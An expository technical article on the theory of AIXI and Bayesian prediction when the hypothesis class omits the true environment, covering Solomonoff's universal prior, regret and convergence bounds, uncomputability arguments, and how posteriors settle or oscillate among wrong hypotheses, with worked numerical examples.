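# AIXI with an incomplete hypothesis class: how a Bayesian agent predicts and acts when none of its hypotheses is the true physics

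## How AIXI turns a set of hypotheses into actions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts with a fixed collection of hypotheses about how the world responds to actions. It weighs them by simplicity and by fit with experience, then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged across the weighted hypotheses. Nobody can run AIXI, since it needs unlimited computation, but it is defined precisely enough for theorists to prove things about it. If no hypothesis in the collection describes the real world, the agent cannot add one that does. Experience only shifts weight among the existing hypotheses, so the agent keeps planning from descriptions that are all false. How much this harms its predictions, and how much it harms its actions, depends on the details of the agent's construction.

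### Percepts, environments and weights

At each time step $t$, the agent performs an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$ from the world, consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The full list of actions and percepts so far is the history. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Leike keeps the sets of actions and percepts finite and the rewards between 0 and 1, and gives later rewards less weight, so that sums of reward stay finite and a best policy always exists.

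In this theory, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and every next action. The rule doesn't have to resemble physics. It can be a lookup table or a simulation of a galaxy with a camera in it, as long as it outputs percept probabilities. The next percept may depend on something that happened a million steps ago, and the environment may contain traps from which the agent never recovers. Most of the reinforcement learning literature excludes both possibilities.

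The agent's hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments to which it gives non-zero weight before seeing anything. Write $w(\nu)$ for the prior weight of environment $\nu$. The agent's own prediction is the mixture, the weighted sum of what all the hypotheses predict:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The double bar means "given that the agent performs these actions", and $e_{1:t}$ is short for the percepts from step 1 to step $t$. Once a history has come in, Bayes' rule turns each prior weight into a posterior weight:

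$$w(\nu \mid \text{history}) = w(\nu) \cdot \frac{\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}$$

The fraction exceeds 1 for a hypothesis that gave the actual percepts more probability than the mixture did, so that hypothesis gains weight and the combined weight of the others falls. A hypothesis with prior weight zero keeps weight zero, because the rule only multiplies weights. Leike notes that such a hypothesis is refuted from the beginning, which is bad if it happens to be true.

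### The universal prior

Where should the prior weights come from? AIXI takes its answer from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a prior over everything a computer could output. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run, and feed it random bits from a fair coin in place of a program. The chance that the first $L$ flips spell out one particular program of $L$ bits is $2^{-L}$. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

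$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $U$ is the machine, $p$ runs over the programs that produce $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A ten-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a twenty-bit one, which expresses Ockham's razor numerically. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, however long it is.

The only free choice is the universal machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, but the difference never exceeds a fixed constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. Leike warns that this constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine.

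For an agent, the machine gets a second input tape carrying the agent's actions, and it prints a string of percepts. Each random program is then an environment that responds to the agent's actions. Leike credits Wood and colleagues with a proof that this amounts to a Bayesian mixture of the kind above, in which each environment $\nu$ has weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$.

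Many random programs, however, print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. If some of the programs that produce a history print nothing after it, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than one. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows this shortfall. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example in which there is no output at all with probability 1/2, and otherwise the output is an endless sequence of fair coin flips. The first bit is then 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which adds up to only 1/2.

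No algorithm can determine which programs will keep producing proper probabilities forever, so the class has to include programs that don't. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, a sort of death, or as a point where a hypothesis has nothing further to predict. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

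### The action rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ steps, AIXI performs the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big( r_k + \dots + r_m \big) \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over the programs $q$ that print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when they receive the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each such program of length $\ell(q)$ adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and the total is the mixture's probability for one complete history, from the first step to the last. The first $k-1$ steps have already happened, so their values are fixed in the condition under the sum, and a program that gets any of them wrong contributes nothing. AIXI learns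 only by dropping such programs from the sum and has no separate update step.

Next to it stands the reward still to come, $r_k$ to $r_m$. Past rewards are absent because no action can change them.

The expression then alternates between averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions. The innermost pair of operations averages over the last percept and picks the best last action, separately for each way the earlier steps might have gone. The next pair out does the same for the step before, and so on back to the present. The order matters because the agent will have seen percept $k$ before it chooses action $k+1$, so its plan is a tree of if-then branches rather than a fixed list of moves. Hutter compares this with minimax search in games, with averaging in place of the opponent's reply. The outermost step is an "arg max", so it returns the best action rather than its value. The agent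 performs that action, receives a percept, and evaluates the whole expression again with $k+1$ in place of $k$.

Bayes' rule includes a division by the probability of the history. The formula omits it because the divisor is the same for every candidate action and so doesn't change their ranking.

Hutter calls the line "somewhat simplified", and one simplification concerns programs that stop printing before they have produced all $m$ percepts. The last sum omits these programs, along with any reward they would have given before stopping. Leike, who traces this form of the value to Hutter's 2005 book, shows that it does not correctly maximise expected reward. His replacement weights each reward by the probability of the percepts up to and including that reward, regardless of what follows. He regards this as a minor technical correction.

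The corrected value treats missing probability as a chance of receiving no reward from then on. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With the reward at step $t$ discounted by $2^{-t}$, always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth $2 \times (1/4 + 1/16 + \dots) = 2/3$.

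Leike proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable, contrary to Hutter's description. An agent is limit-computable if a program could print a series of guesses at its next action and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. Agents that come within any chosen margin of the best achievable value are limit-computable.

### Two levers and three hypotheses

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. The agent acts for two steps, each time pulling a left or right lever and receiving a reward. Its class contains three hypotheses. Under all three, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.4, but what the right lever gives depends on the hypothesis.

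| Hypothesis | Program length | Prior weight | Right lever pays | Weight if the first pull of the right lever pays 1 | Weight if it pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | always 0 | 0 | 8/9 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | always 1 | 4/5 | 0 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 or 1, by a fair coin | 1/5 | 1/9 |

The prior weights add to 7/8. The missing 1/8 could belong to another three-bit program that prints nothing. It shrinks every total by the same factor, so one can rescale the weights to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and ignore it.

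If only the first step counted, the left lever would be the better choice. It pays 0.4, while the right lever's expected payment is $2/7 + 1/2 \times 1/7 = 5/14$, or about 0.357.

Over two steps the answer changes. Suppose the agent pulls right first. With probability 5/14 it receives 1. That result eliminates A, and it takes C's weight from 1/8 down to 1/16 while B keeps its full 1/4, so the posterior weights are 4/5 for B and 1/5 for C. The right lever's expected payment is now 0.9, and the agent pulls it again. With probability 9/14 the first pull pays nothing. Then B is gone, A has weight 8/9, the right lever's expected payment is down to 1/18, and the agent retreats to the left lever and its 0.4. Altogether, pulling right first is worth

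$$\tfrac{5}{14}(1 + 0.9) + \tfrac{9}{14}(0 + 0.4) \approx 0.936$$

Pulling left first teaches the agent nothing, because the three hypotheses agree about the left lever. Its best second pull is then left again, for a total expected reward of 0.8. So the agent pulls right first, giving up a little expected reward now for information it can use at the next step. This exploration comes from the formula's alternating maximums and sums, not from a term that rewards curiosity. The second maximum is inside the sum over the first percept, so the agent can choose its second action based on what it saw.

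Hypothesis C models the result as a coin flip, so neither result rules it out, but the first pull still eliminates half of the programs that make it up. Hutter points out that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, and C is a mixture of programs, one for each way the coin might fall.

### Larger and smaller classes

The same arithmetic works for any countable class with positive weights. The general Bayesian agent forms the mixture and follows a policy that maximises expected reward in it. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call every agent of this form AIXI. Hutter and Leike use the name only for the agent with the universal prior over all environments, semimeasures included, whose percept probabilities some program can approximate from below. This class includes every computable environment. The narrower usage is better where the contents of the class matter,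 because an agent with three hypotheses uses the same formula as an agent with all computable ones, but its class is much less likely to include the truth.

In practice, people can only run agents with smaller hypothesis classes. The program MC-AIXI-CTW, which Hutter describes as the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI up to 2012, learned TicTacToe, Kuhn poker and a version of Pacman without receiving the rules. It samples possible futures, whereas AIXI sums over all of them. Its hypotheses are context trees, which predict the next symbol from a bounded stretch of recent history, so its class excludes any world where the current percept depends on something older than that stretch.

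AIXI-tl, Hutter's scaled-down version of AIXI, bounds program length by $l$ and running time by $t$. As Leike describes it, these bounds apply to policies rather than hypotheses. An automated theorem prover looks for the policy with the best provable value among those that a program of at most $l$ bits can compute in time $t$. Unlike AIXI, the agent therefore needs a system of axioms, which must be neither too weak nor too strong. Leike notes that AIXI-tl does not converge to AIXI as the bounds grow. He prefers a different computable version, which runs the limit-computable approximation of AIXI for a fixed number of steps and acts on the result, though neither version is feasible in practice.

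### When the class leaves out the truth

A learning problem is realizable if the hypothesis class contains the environment that generates the percepts. The agent then has a grain of truth, meaning it assigns non-zero prior weight to the true environment. If the class does not contain the true environment, the class is misspecified and the problem is nonrealizable.

Suppose the right lever pays 0 on the first pull and 1 on every later pull, a pattern that none of the three hypotheses predicts. The agent pulls right, receives 0, and ends up with weight 8/9 on A and 1/9 on C. It then expects 1/18 from a lever that is about to pay 1, so it stops pulling it. The agent's posterior weights still add up to one, as they would if A were true, because Bayes' rule divides all of its belief among the hypotheses it has and leaves none for the possibility that they are all false.

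Much of the theory assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true environment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call Universal AI, the theoretical endpoint that AIXI formalises, "theoretically well understood". That is fair if the assumption holds, at least approximately. Leike states at the outset that his results concern the realizable case, where it does hold, and the standard bounds on prediction error require the class to contain the truth or something close to it. Agents that don't model the world can need a similar assumption. Kim and Lee's agent predicts its own future reward directly, with no hypotheses about environments, but their optimality proof still requires the correct reward-predictor to be among its candidates.

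Leike argues that the assumption is weak if the class is large enough, and that is reasonable for the class of all computable environments, which contains every finite program, including any that might generate our own physics. But the true environment can be missing from a class for several reasons. The simplest is that a designer left it out, either to make the agent runnable, as with the context trees, or for the sake of argument, as with AIXI-atomic, a thought-experiment variant that considers only universes made of classical atoms.

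The true physics may also be uncomputable. Leike thinks this is unlikely, arguing that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and that a finite volume with finite energy holds only a finite amount of information. His argument relies on present theories, which might be wrong.

The last way the hypothesis class can exclude the true world does not depend on what physics turns out to be. Leike's setup, like Hutter's, is dualistic in that the agent stands outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This suits a chess program well enough, but a real agent is physical, and the world it has to predict includes the machinery it predicts with. AIXI is incomputable but considers only computable worlds, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains an AIXI, whether itself or another.

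## What Bayesian prediction guarantees with and without the truth in the class

Even when every hypothesis in the class is false, the mixture's predictions can't be much worse than those of the best of them on any sequence of observations. This is easiest to see without actions, so suppose for now that a predictor only watches a sequence of symbols $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and gives a probability for each next one.

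### A bound that needs no true hypothesis

The standard score for such a predictor is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that then appeared. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss is 0 bits if the predictor gave the symbol probability 1, 1 bit if it gave 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave 1/1024. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of that probability.

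The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, one for each hypothesis, so it is at least as large as any single term. For every hypothesis $\nu$ and every string,

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x_{1:n}) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

The first line is the dominance property, and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the second. The second line bounds the mixture's regret relative to $\nu$, which is the mixture's total loss minus that of $\nu$. Sterkenburg (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Solomonoff induction* and stresses that the bound is a constant and holds for each individual sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence came from.

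Under the universal prior, a program of 100 bits has weight $2^{-100}$. Yet the mixture's regret relative to that program is at most 100 bits over all time, which averages to at most 0.0001 bits per symbol over the first million symbols. If the program predicts every symbol correctly and with certainty, the mixture can give the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, because each time adds at least one bit to its loss. If the program is a rough rule that loses 4,000 bits on the first 10,000 symbols, the mixture loses at most 4,100 bits on them. It may lose far less if another hypothesis predicts better.

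Low regret is compatible with bad predictions. Suppose the predictor watches someone else keep pulling the lever that pays 0 once and 1 ever after. The first payment, 0, eliminates B (always 1), and the second, 1, eliminates A (always 0). From then on the mixture is just C, the fair coin, so it never learns the pattern and keeps giving probability 1/2 to a payment that always comes. After $n$ pulls, for any $n$ above 1, C has lost $n$ bits. The mixture, in which C began with a rescaled weight of 1/7, has lost $n + \log_2 7$, or about $n + 2.8$. Its regret relative to C is therefore $\log_2 7$ bits, exactly the maximum the inequality allows.

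### What a true hypothesis adds

Now suppose that the true process $\mu$ is in the class, with weight $w(\mu)$. One can then take the regret relative to $\mu$ and average it over the sequences that $\mu$ produces:

$$D_n(\mu \,\|\, \xi) = \mathbf{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The quantity on the left is the KL divergence over $n$ symbols, the average extra log loss from predicting with $\xi$ in place of the true process. (Natural logarithms are customary here. They measure loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) The divergence splits into one expected term per symbol. Each term is at least as large as the squared differences between the two predictors' probabilities for that symbol, added up over the alphabet. Therefore

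$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E} \sum_{a} \big(\mu(a \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$ and $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. The right-hand side doesn't grow with $n$. An endless sum of squared errors with a finite total must have terms that shrink to zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences to which $\mu$ gives probability zero.

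For the universal prior, this is Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem, and the bound becomes $K(\mu) \ln 2$. If the true process has a 100-bit program, the total expected squared error is at most about 69. A rule in Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* then implies that the mixture's probability for the next symbol should be off by more than 0.1 at fewer than 7,000 steps, however long the sequence runs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a simpler bound for deterministic processes. The amounts by which the mixture's probability for the actual next symbol falls short of 1 add up to at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the sequence.

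Neither proof relies on simplicity, since both work for any prior that gives $\mu$ a positive weight. Sterkenburg therefore argues that Ockham's razor adds nothing to the explanation of why the method is reliable. The weights do affect the size of the bound. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that no other prior with a short computable description improves on $K(\mu) \ln 2$ by more than a constant, and that for most processes a number of errors proportional to $K(\mu)$ is unavoidable.

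The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter notes that after $n$ ones in a row, the universal predictor's probability for a zero is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, so it jumps whenever $n$ has a short description. If each one stands for a sunrise, the predictor gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day $2^{20}$ than on a day whose number is about as large but has no short description.

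The bound on total error can also be far too pessimistic. In another of Hutter's examples, every observation is the same picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound then allows roughly a million mistakes, though anyone who has seen the picture twice will expect it again. A sharper bound covers only future errors, given the data so far. It falls to a small constant after the first picture, which contains nearly all the information about the process.

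### Taking the true process out

With $\mu$ outside the class, most of the proof survives. The divergence still splits into one term per symbol, and each term still exceeds the squared error, because both steps hold for any two probability distributions. What fails is the last inequality, $D_n(\mu\|\xi) \le \ln(1/w(\mu))$. It came from dominance over $\mu$ itself, and $w(\mu)$ is now zero. One can still use dominance over any hypothesis $\nu$ that is in the class, which gives

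$$D_n(\mu \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; D_n(\mu \,\|\, \nu) + \ln \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

The new term is the hypothesis's own divergence from the truth, and the guarantees that still hold for the mixture depend on how fast this term grows.

Hutter points out that if it stays below some constant $c$ forever, the old bound holds as if the true process had been in the class with weight $w(\nu)e^{-c}$. There is also no problem if the truth is a weighted average of finitely many hypotheses in the class, such as a world that tosses a coin once and then behaves like either A or B forever.

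The divergence may also grow without limit but slowly. This happens with a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number. No program can predict with exactly that probability, so the true process is missing even from the universal class. But a short program can compute Laplace's rule, which gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to $(\text{heads}+1)/(\text{tosses}+2)$. The rule's divergence from the true coin grows only like half the logarithm of the number of tosses, or about 7 nats after a million tosses of a roughly fair coin, so the average per toss goes to zero. The universal mixture does as well as Laplace's rule up to a constant, and Hutter extends this to every computable predictor, whether or not the true process is computable. This agrees with Leike's remark that Solomonoff induction may converge even on some incomputable processes.

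In the third case the divergence grows in proportion to $n$, as it does with the lever. Hypothesis C loses one more bit per pull than the true rule, so the right-hand side rises by $\ln 2$ nats with every pull. The bound therefore allows a fixed error at every step forever. The only remaining guarantee is that, in the long run, the mixture's loss per symbol is no higher than that of any hypothesis in the class.

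A guarantee on log loss is not enough for many purposes. In *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list other things that can go wrong when the truth is not in the class. The probabilities may be uncalibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen much more or less often than that. Estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, estimates of hidden quantities may also be bad, and the agent may fail to identify what causes what. The posterior weights may swing back and forth forever. Demski and Garrabrant know of no optimality result for actions that doesn't assume realizability.

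### Belief in a hypothesis, or trust in a forecaster

The two guarantees suggest two ways to interpret the weights. In the first, $w(\nu)$ is the agent's degree of belief that $\nu$ is the process generating the observations. The relevant guarantee is convergence to the truth, which depends on the truth being in the class. In the second, each hypothesis is a forecaster, and $w(\nu)$ is the share of trust the agent places in it. No forecaster has to be right about how the world works. The relevant guarantee is the regret bound, which ensures that the agent's total loss from pooling the forecasts is at most slightly higher than if it had followed the best forecaster from the start.

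Bayes' rule uses the same arithmetic to revise trust as to revise belief. Sterkenburg calls the two virtues universal reliability and universal optimality. He compares universal optimality with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no method is certain to succeed, but tried to show that induction succeeds whenever success is possible. Demski and Garrabrant speak of "experts", and Wyeth and Hutter likewise describe a view of the mixture as a practical way to combine predictions.

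AIXI's assumptions depend on whether its weights express belief or trust. If they express belief, putting all the weight on computable environments commits the agent to the claim that some computable process generates its observations, a claim Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. If they express trust, computability restricts only the mixture's competitors. Any algorithm someone might use to try to out-predict the mixture is already in it, however nature works. This is why MIRI can say that AIXI does not assume a computable world, only that every possible algorithm is computable.

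That is a fair defence of AIXI's predictions, but the regret bound does not guarantee convergence. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture can fail to converge to correct predictions on a sequence even when some forecaster in the pool does. That forecaster may converge so slowly that its total loss grows without limit, and the mixture can then keep making large mistakes, though ever more rarely.

The bound also needs a positive weight for every competitor, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) proves that there is an uncountable set of forecasters for which some predictor's average regret per symbol goes to zero whatever process generates the data. Yet every Bayesian mixture over the same set has, for some process, an average regret that stays above a fixed positive constant. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) explains that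 this result concerns the non-realizable case, where the data may come from outside the set. AIXI avoids the problem because there are only countably many programs, but a statistician who mixes over a continuous family can't take the log-loss guarantee for granted.

### The cost of choosing a machine

For the universal prior, $\log(1/w)$ is a program length, so changing the universal machine shifts the regret bound by at most the length, in bits, of a program that translates between the two machines. Leike observes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of machine.

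The larger $c$ is, the more observations it takes for the regret bound to become informative. Hutter treats a constant of 100 as harmless, and perhaps even $2^{30}$, about a billion. But a predictor that guesses blindly, giving every bit a probability of 1/2, loses only one bit per step, so it would satisfy a regret bound of a billion bits throughout the first billion binary observations.

Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical program that translates between universal machines. The shortest program that fits ten zeros may continue with zeros on one machine and switch to ones on another. He replies that no real predictor starts from nothing, and proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the new sequence and predicting the continuation of the combined string. That string is long enough that the choice among reasonable machines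 matters much less.

The other common reply, that predictors based on different machines converge to one another as data accumulate, holds if the data come from a computable process, because each predictor then converges to the true probabilities. It doesn't hold in general. Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree, so the choice of machine may permanently affect the predictions of an agent whose world is outside its class. The reply therefore relies on realizability, the assumption that the regret bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

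### Approximations that never agree

No computer can run the universal mixture, by an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step, then choosing a bit to which it assigned at most 1/2. The predictor's loss is at least one bit at every step. This procedure is itself a program for the sequence, so the sequence is computable, and a predictor that runs this program has zero loss. Therefore no computable predictor has bounded regret relative to every computable predictor. The universal mixture does, so it isn't computable.

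This is awkward for the pooling reading, which restricted the competitors to algorithms because people can use only algorithms. By that standard, the mixture is not a usable method. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin enlarged the class to include semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and their mixture belongs to that larger class. But a prediction is a ratio of two quantities that can be approximated from below, and Sterkenburg proves that the mixture's predictions cannot be.

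Defenders usually answer that computable approximations are good enough. Sterkenburg reports an argument by Neth (*Philosophy of Science*, 2023) that they cannot combine this answer with the one about convergence between machines. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are two computable approximations to Solomonoff prediction, and the data are the sequence that Putnam's recipe builds against $p$. Then $p$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. If $q$ happens to include the program for the sequence, its probability for the correct next bit goes to 1, so the two predictors never converge even though they receive the same computable data. Defenders who rely on convergence therefore have to keep the uncomputable ideal. If they rely on approximation instead, they have to justify their choice of machine and approximation method.

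Solomonoff replied that the ideal can serve as a "gold standard". Approximations get closer to it as one raises the limits on program length and running time, and Hutter points to compression programs and other crude approximations that researchers have applied successfully to many problems. Sterkenburg doubts that the standard gives much guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits. He thinks it is more useful to ask what assumptions a method builds in and what kind of data they suit.

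Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bound the error of a predictor that approximates a Bayesian mixture, because training a language model to minimise log loss yields, at best, such an approximation. They prove that if the predictor's KL divergence from the mixture is at most $\eta$ bits, its total expected squared error in a true environment of weight $w$ is at most about $1.1 \times (\log_2(1/w) + \eta/w)$. This bound is finite, but the second term can be huge. For an environment of weight $2^{-20}$, the error is at most about 14 for the exact mixture, while the bound for an approximation with a gap of only 0.01 bits is about 11,500.

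Li and Teng show that the extra term is unavoidable. Suppose a world's early output had a probability of only about $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. An approximation that copies the mixture everywhere else, but guesses blindly for $N$ steps after exactly that output, adds at most $N \times 2^{-20}$ bits to the gap, because the mixture gives that output so little probability. A gap of 0.01 bits therefore allows about 10,000 blind guesses, and in this world the predictor makes all of them. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the extra error is only of the order of $\eta$, so an approximation can do well on typical tasks and fail badly in a rare environment.

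Putnam's argument implies that this result helps only for a limited number of observations. If a computable predictor stayed within a finite gap of the universal mixture forever, Li and Teng's bound would make it converge on every computable sequence, including the one built to defeat it. The gap between any computable approximation and the universal mixture must therefore grow without limit.

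## Where belief settles when every hypothesis is wrong

The regret bound limits how badly the mixture predicts, but it doesn't determine which hypotheses end up with the weight. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the weight usually gathers on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the source, even if that divergence is large.

### The closest hypothesis wins

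Compare two hypotheses, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, that both treat the observations as independent. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by a ratio of probabilities at each step, so the log odds are a running sum:

$$\ln \frac{w(\nu_1 \mid x_{1:n})}{w(\nu_2 \mid x_{1:n})} = \ln \frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{\nu_1(x_t)}{\nu_2(x_t)}$$

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum tends to $D(\mu\|\nu_2) - D(\mu\|\nu_1)$, where $\mu$ is the true source and $D$ is the divergence for a single observation. If $\nu_1$ has the smaller divergence, the log odds in its favour grow in proportion to $n$. The prior odds add only a constant to the log odds, so they soon stop mattering.

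Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values, which he called the asymptotic carrier. The set depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution, and it may contain more than one point. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) explains that this concentration means the posterior weight inside any open set around the best-fitting parameters goes to 1 with probability one. The remaining weight shrinks but may move to ever more extreme values, so the posterior average of a parameter need not converge.

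Besides independence, convergence to the closest hypothesis requires a prior that gives weight to its neighbourhood and a class that isn't too rich. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions for belief to converge to a single point and showed that it does so for exponential models, which include coins and bell curves, under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). In their theorem, belief concentrates faster or slower depending on the size of the class and the prior weight near the closest hypothesis.

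As an example, take a fair coin and a class of two hypotheses with equal prior weight. Heads has probability 0.3 under one and 0.6 under the other.

$$D(0.5\,\|\,0.3) = \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.3} + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.087$$

$$D(0.5\,\|\,0.6) = \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.6} + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.020$$

Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. On average the log odds rise by the difference of the two divergences, about 0.067 per toss. After 100 tosses there is still a 14% chance of 44 or fewer heads, in which case the agent favours 0.3. After 1,000 tosses the expected log odds are about 67, which corresponds to odds of roughly $10^{29}$ to 1. From then on the agent is practically certain of 0.6, and further tosses will almost surely never make it favour 0.3.

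### Two equally wrong coins

Now let the two hypotheses be 0.4 and 0.6. They are equally far from the fair coin, so the log odds have no drift. Each head adds $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$ to the log odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount. After $n$ tosses the log odds are $\ln 1.5$ times the surplus of heads over tails, so they follow a random walk.

This random walk never settles. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) points out that, for any such symmetric pair, the log odds almost surely reach arbitrarily large values in both directions, infinitely often. The agent also spends most of its time strongly favouring one hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses the surplus is typically around 100 one way or the other, so the odds are about $10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of one of two equally bad hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) work out the same case with 0.2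 and 0.8 in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. At every sample size $n$, the less favoured hypothesis has a weight of about $2^{-\sqrt{n}/2}$ or less with probability at least 0.32.

Biologists have run into this problem when inferring evolutionary trees from molecular sequences, where Bayesian methods often give implausibly high probabilities to particular trees. In *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, Yang and Zhu (2018) suggest that this happens because the method tends to support one model with high confidence and reject the others when the competing models are nearly equally wrong.

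An agent that kept a weight of 1/2 on each coin would give heads a probability of $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$, which is exactly right. Bayesian updating doesn't settle on these weights because the mixture describes a world in which someone picks one of two bent coins at the start and tosses it forever. In that world, 100 more heads than tails would be overwhelming evidence for the 0.6 coin. Constant equal weights would suit a world in which someone picks between the coins again before every toss, but the prior gives that world zero weight.

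A formula in Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, shows what the posterior optimises in either case. Among all ways $q$ of distributing weight over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimises

$$\mathbf{E}_{\nu \sim q}\big[-\ln \nu(x_{1:n})\big] + D(q \,\|\, w)$$

The second term penalises distance from the prior. The first is the average of the hypotheses' separate losses, and it does not measure how well their forecasts do when pooled. With a surplus of heads, the 0.6 coin has the lower loss, so moving weight to it lowers the first term, even though the pooled forecast predicts better than either coin.

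The regret bound still holds, because it compares the mixture only with the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, each of which loses on average 0.020 nats more per toss than a fair coin would. Adding the fair coin to the class would solve the problem. So would including every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, as Grünwald and van Ommen note for their pair. AIXI's universal class avoids the problem because a short program can average the two coins' forecasts afresh at each toss. Statisticians tend to trust Bayesian weights more when they cover a continuous range than when they cover a few separate models. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes this preference because one can embed separate models in a continuous range or divide a range into separate models, and it calls for a theory that covers both.

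### Calibration, means, hidden quantities and causes

Demski and Garrabrant's list of failures, compiled for MIRI, puts endless oscillation first and bad calibration second. The agent that settled on 0.6 keeps assigning heads a 60% chance, although heads comes up half the time. An agent's ranges for unknown quantities can also be wrong. Suppose an agent estimates a length from repeated measurements, and every hypothesis in its class assumes a typical error of 1 mm when the real one is 3 mm. Its estimate converges to the right length, but its 95% interval is three times too narrow and contains the true length only about 49% of the time. More measurements shrink the interval and the actual error at the same rate, so the interval's coverage stays at about 49%. Jewson contrasts this with a bad prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

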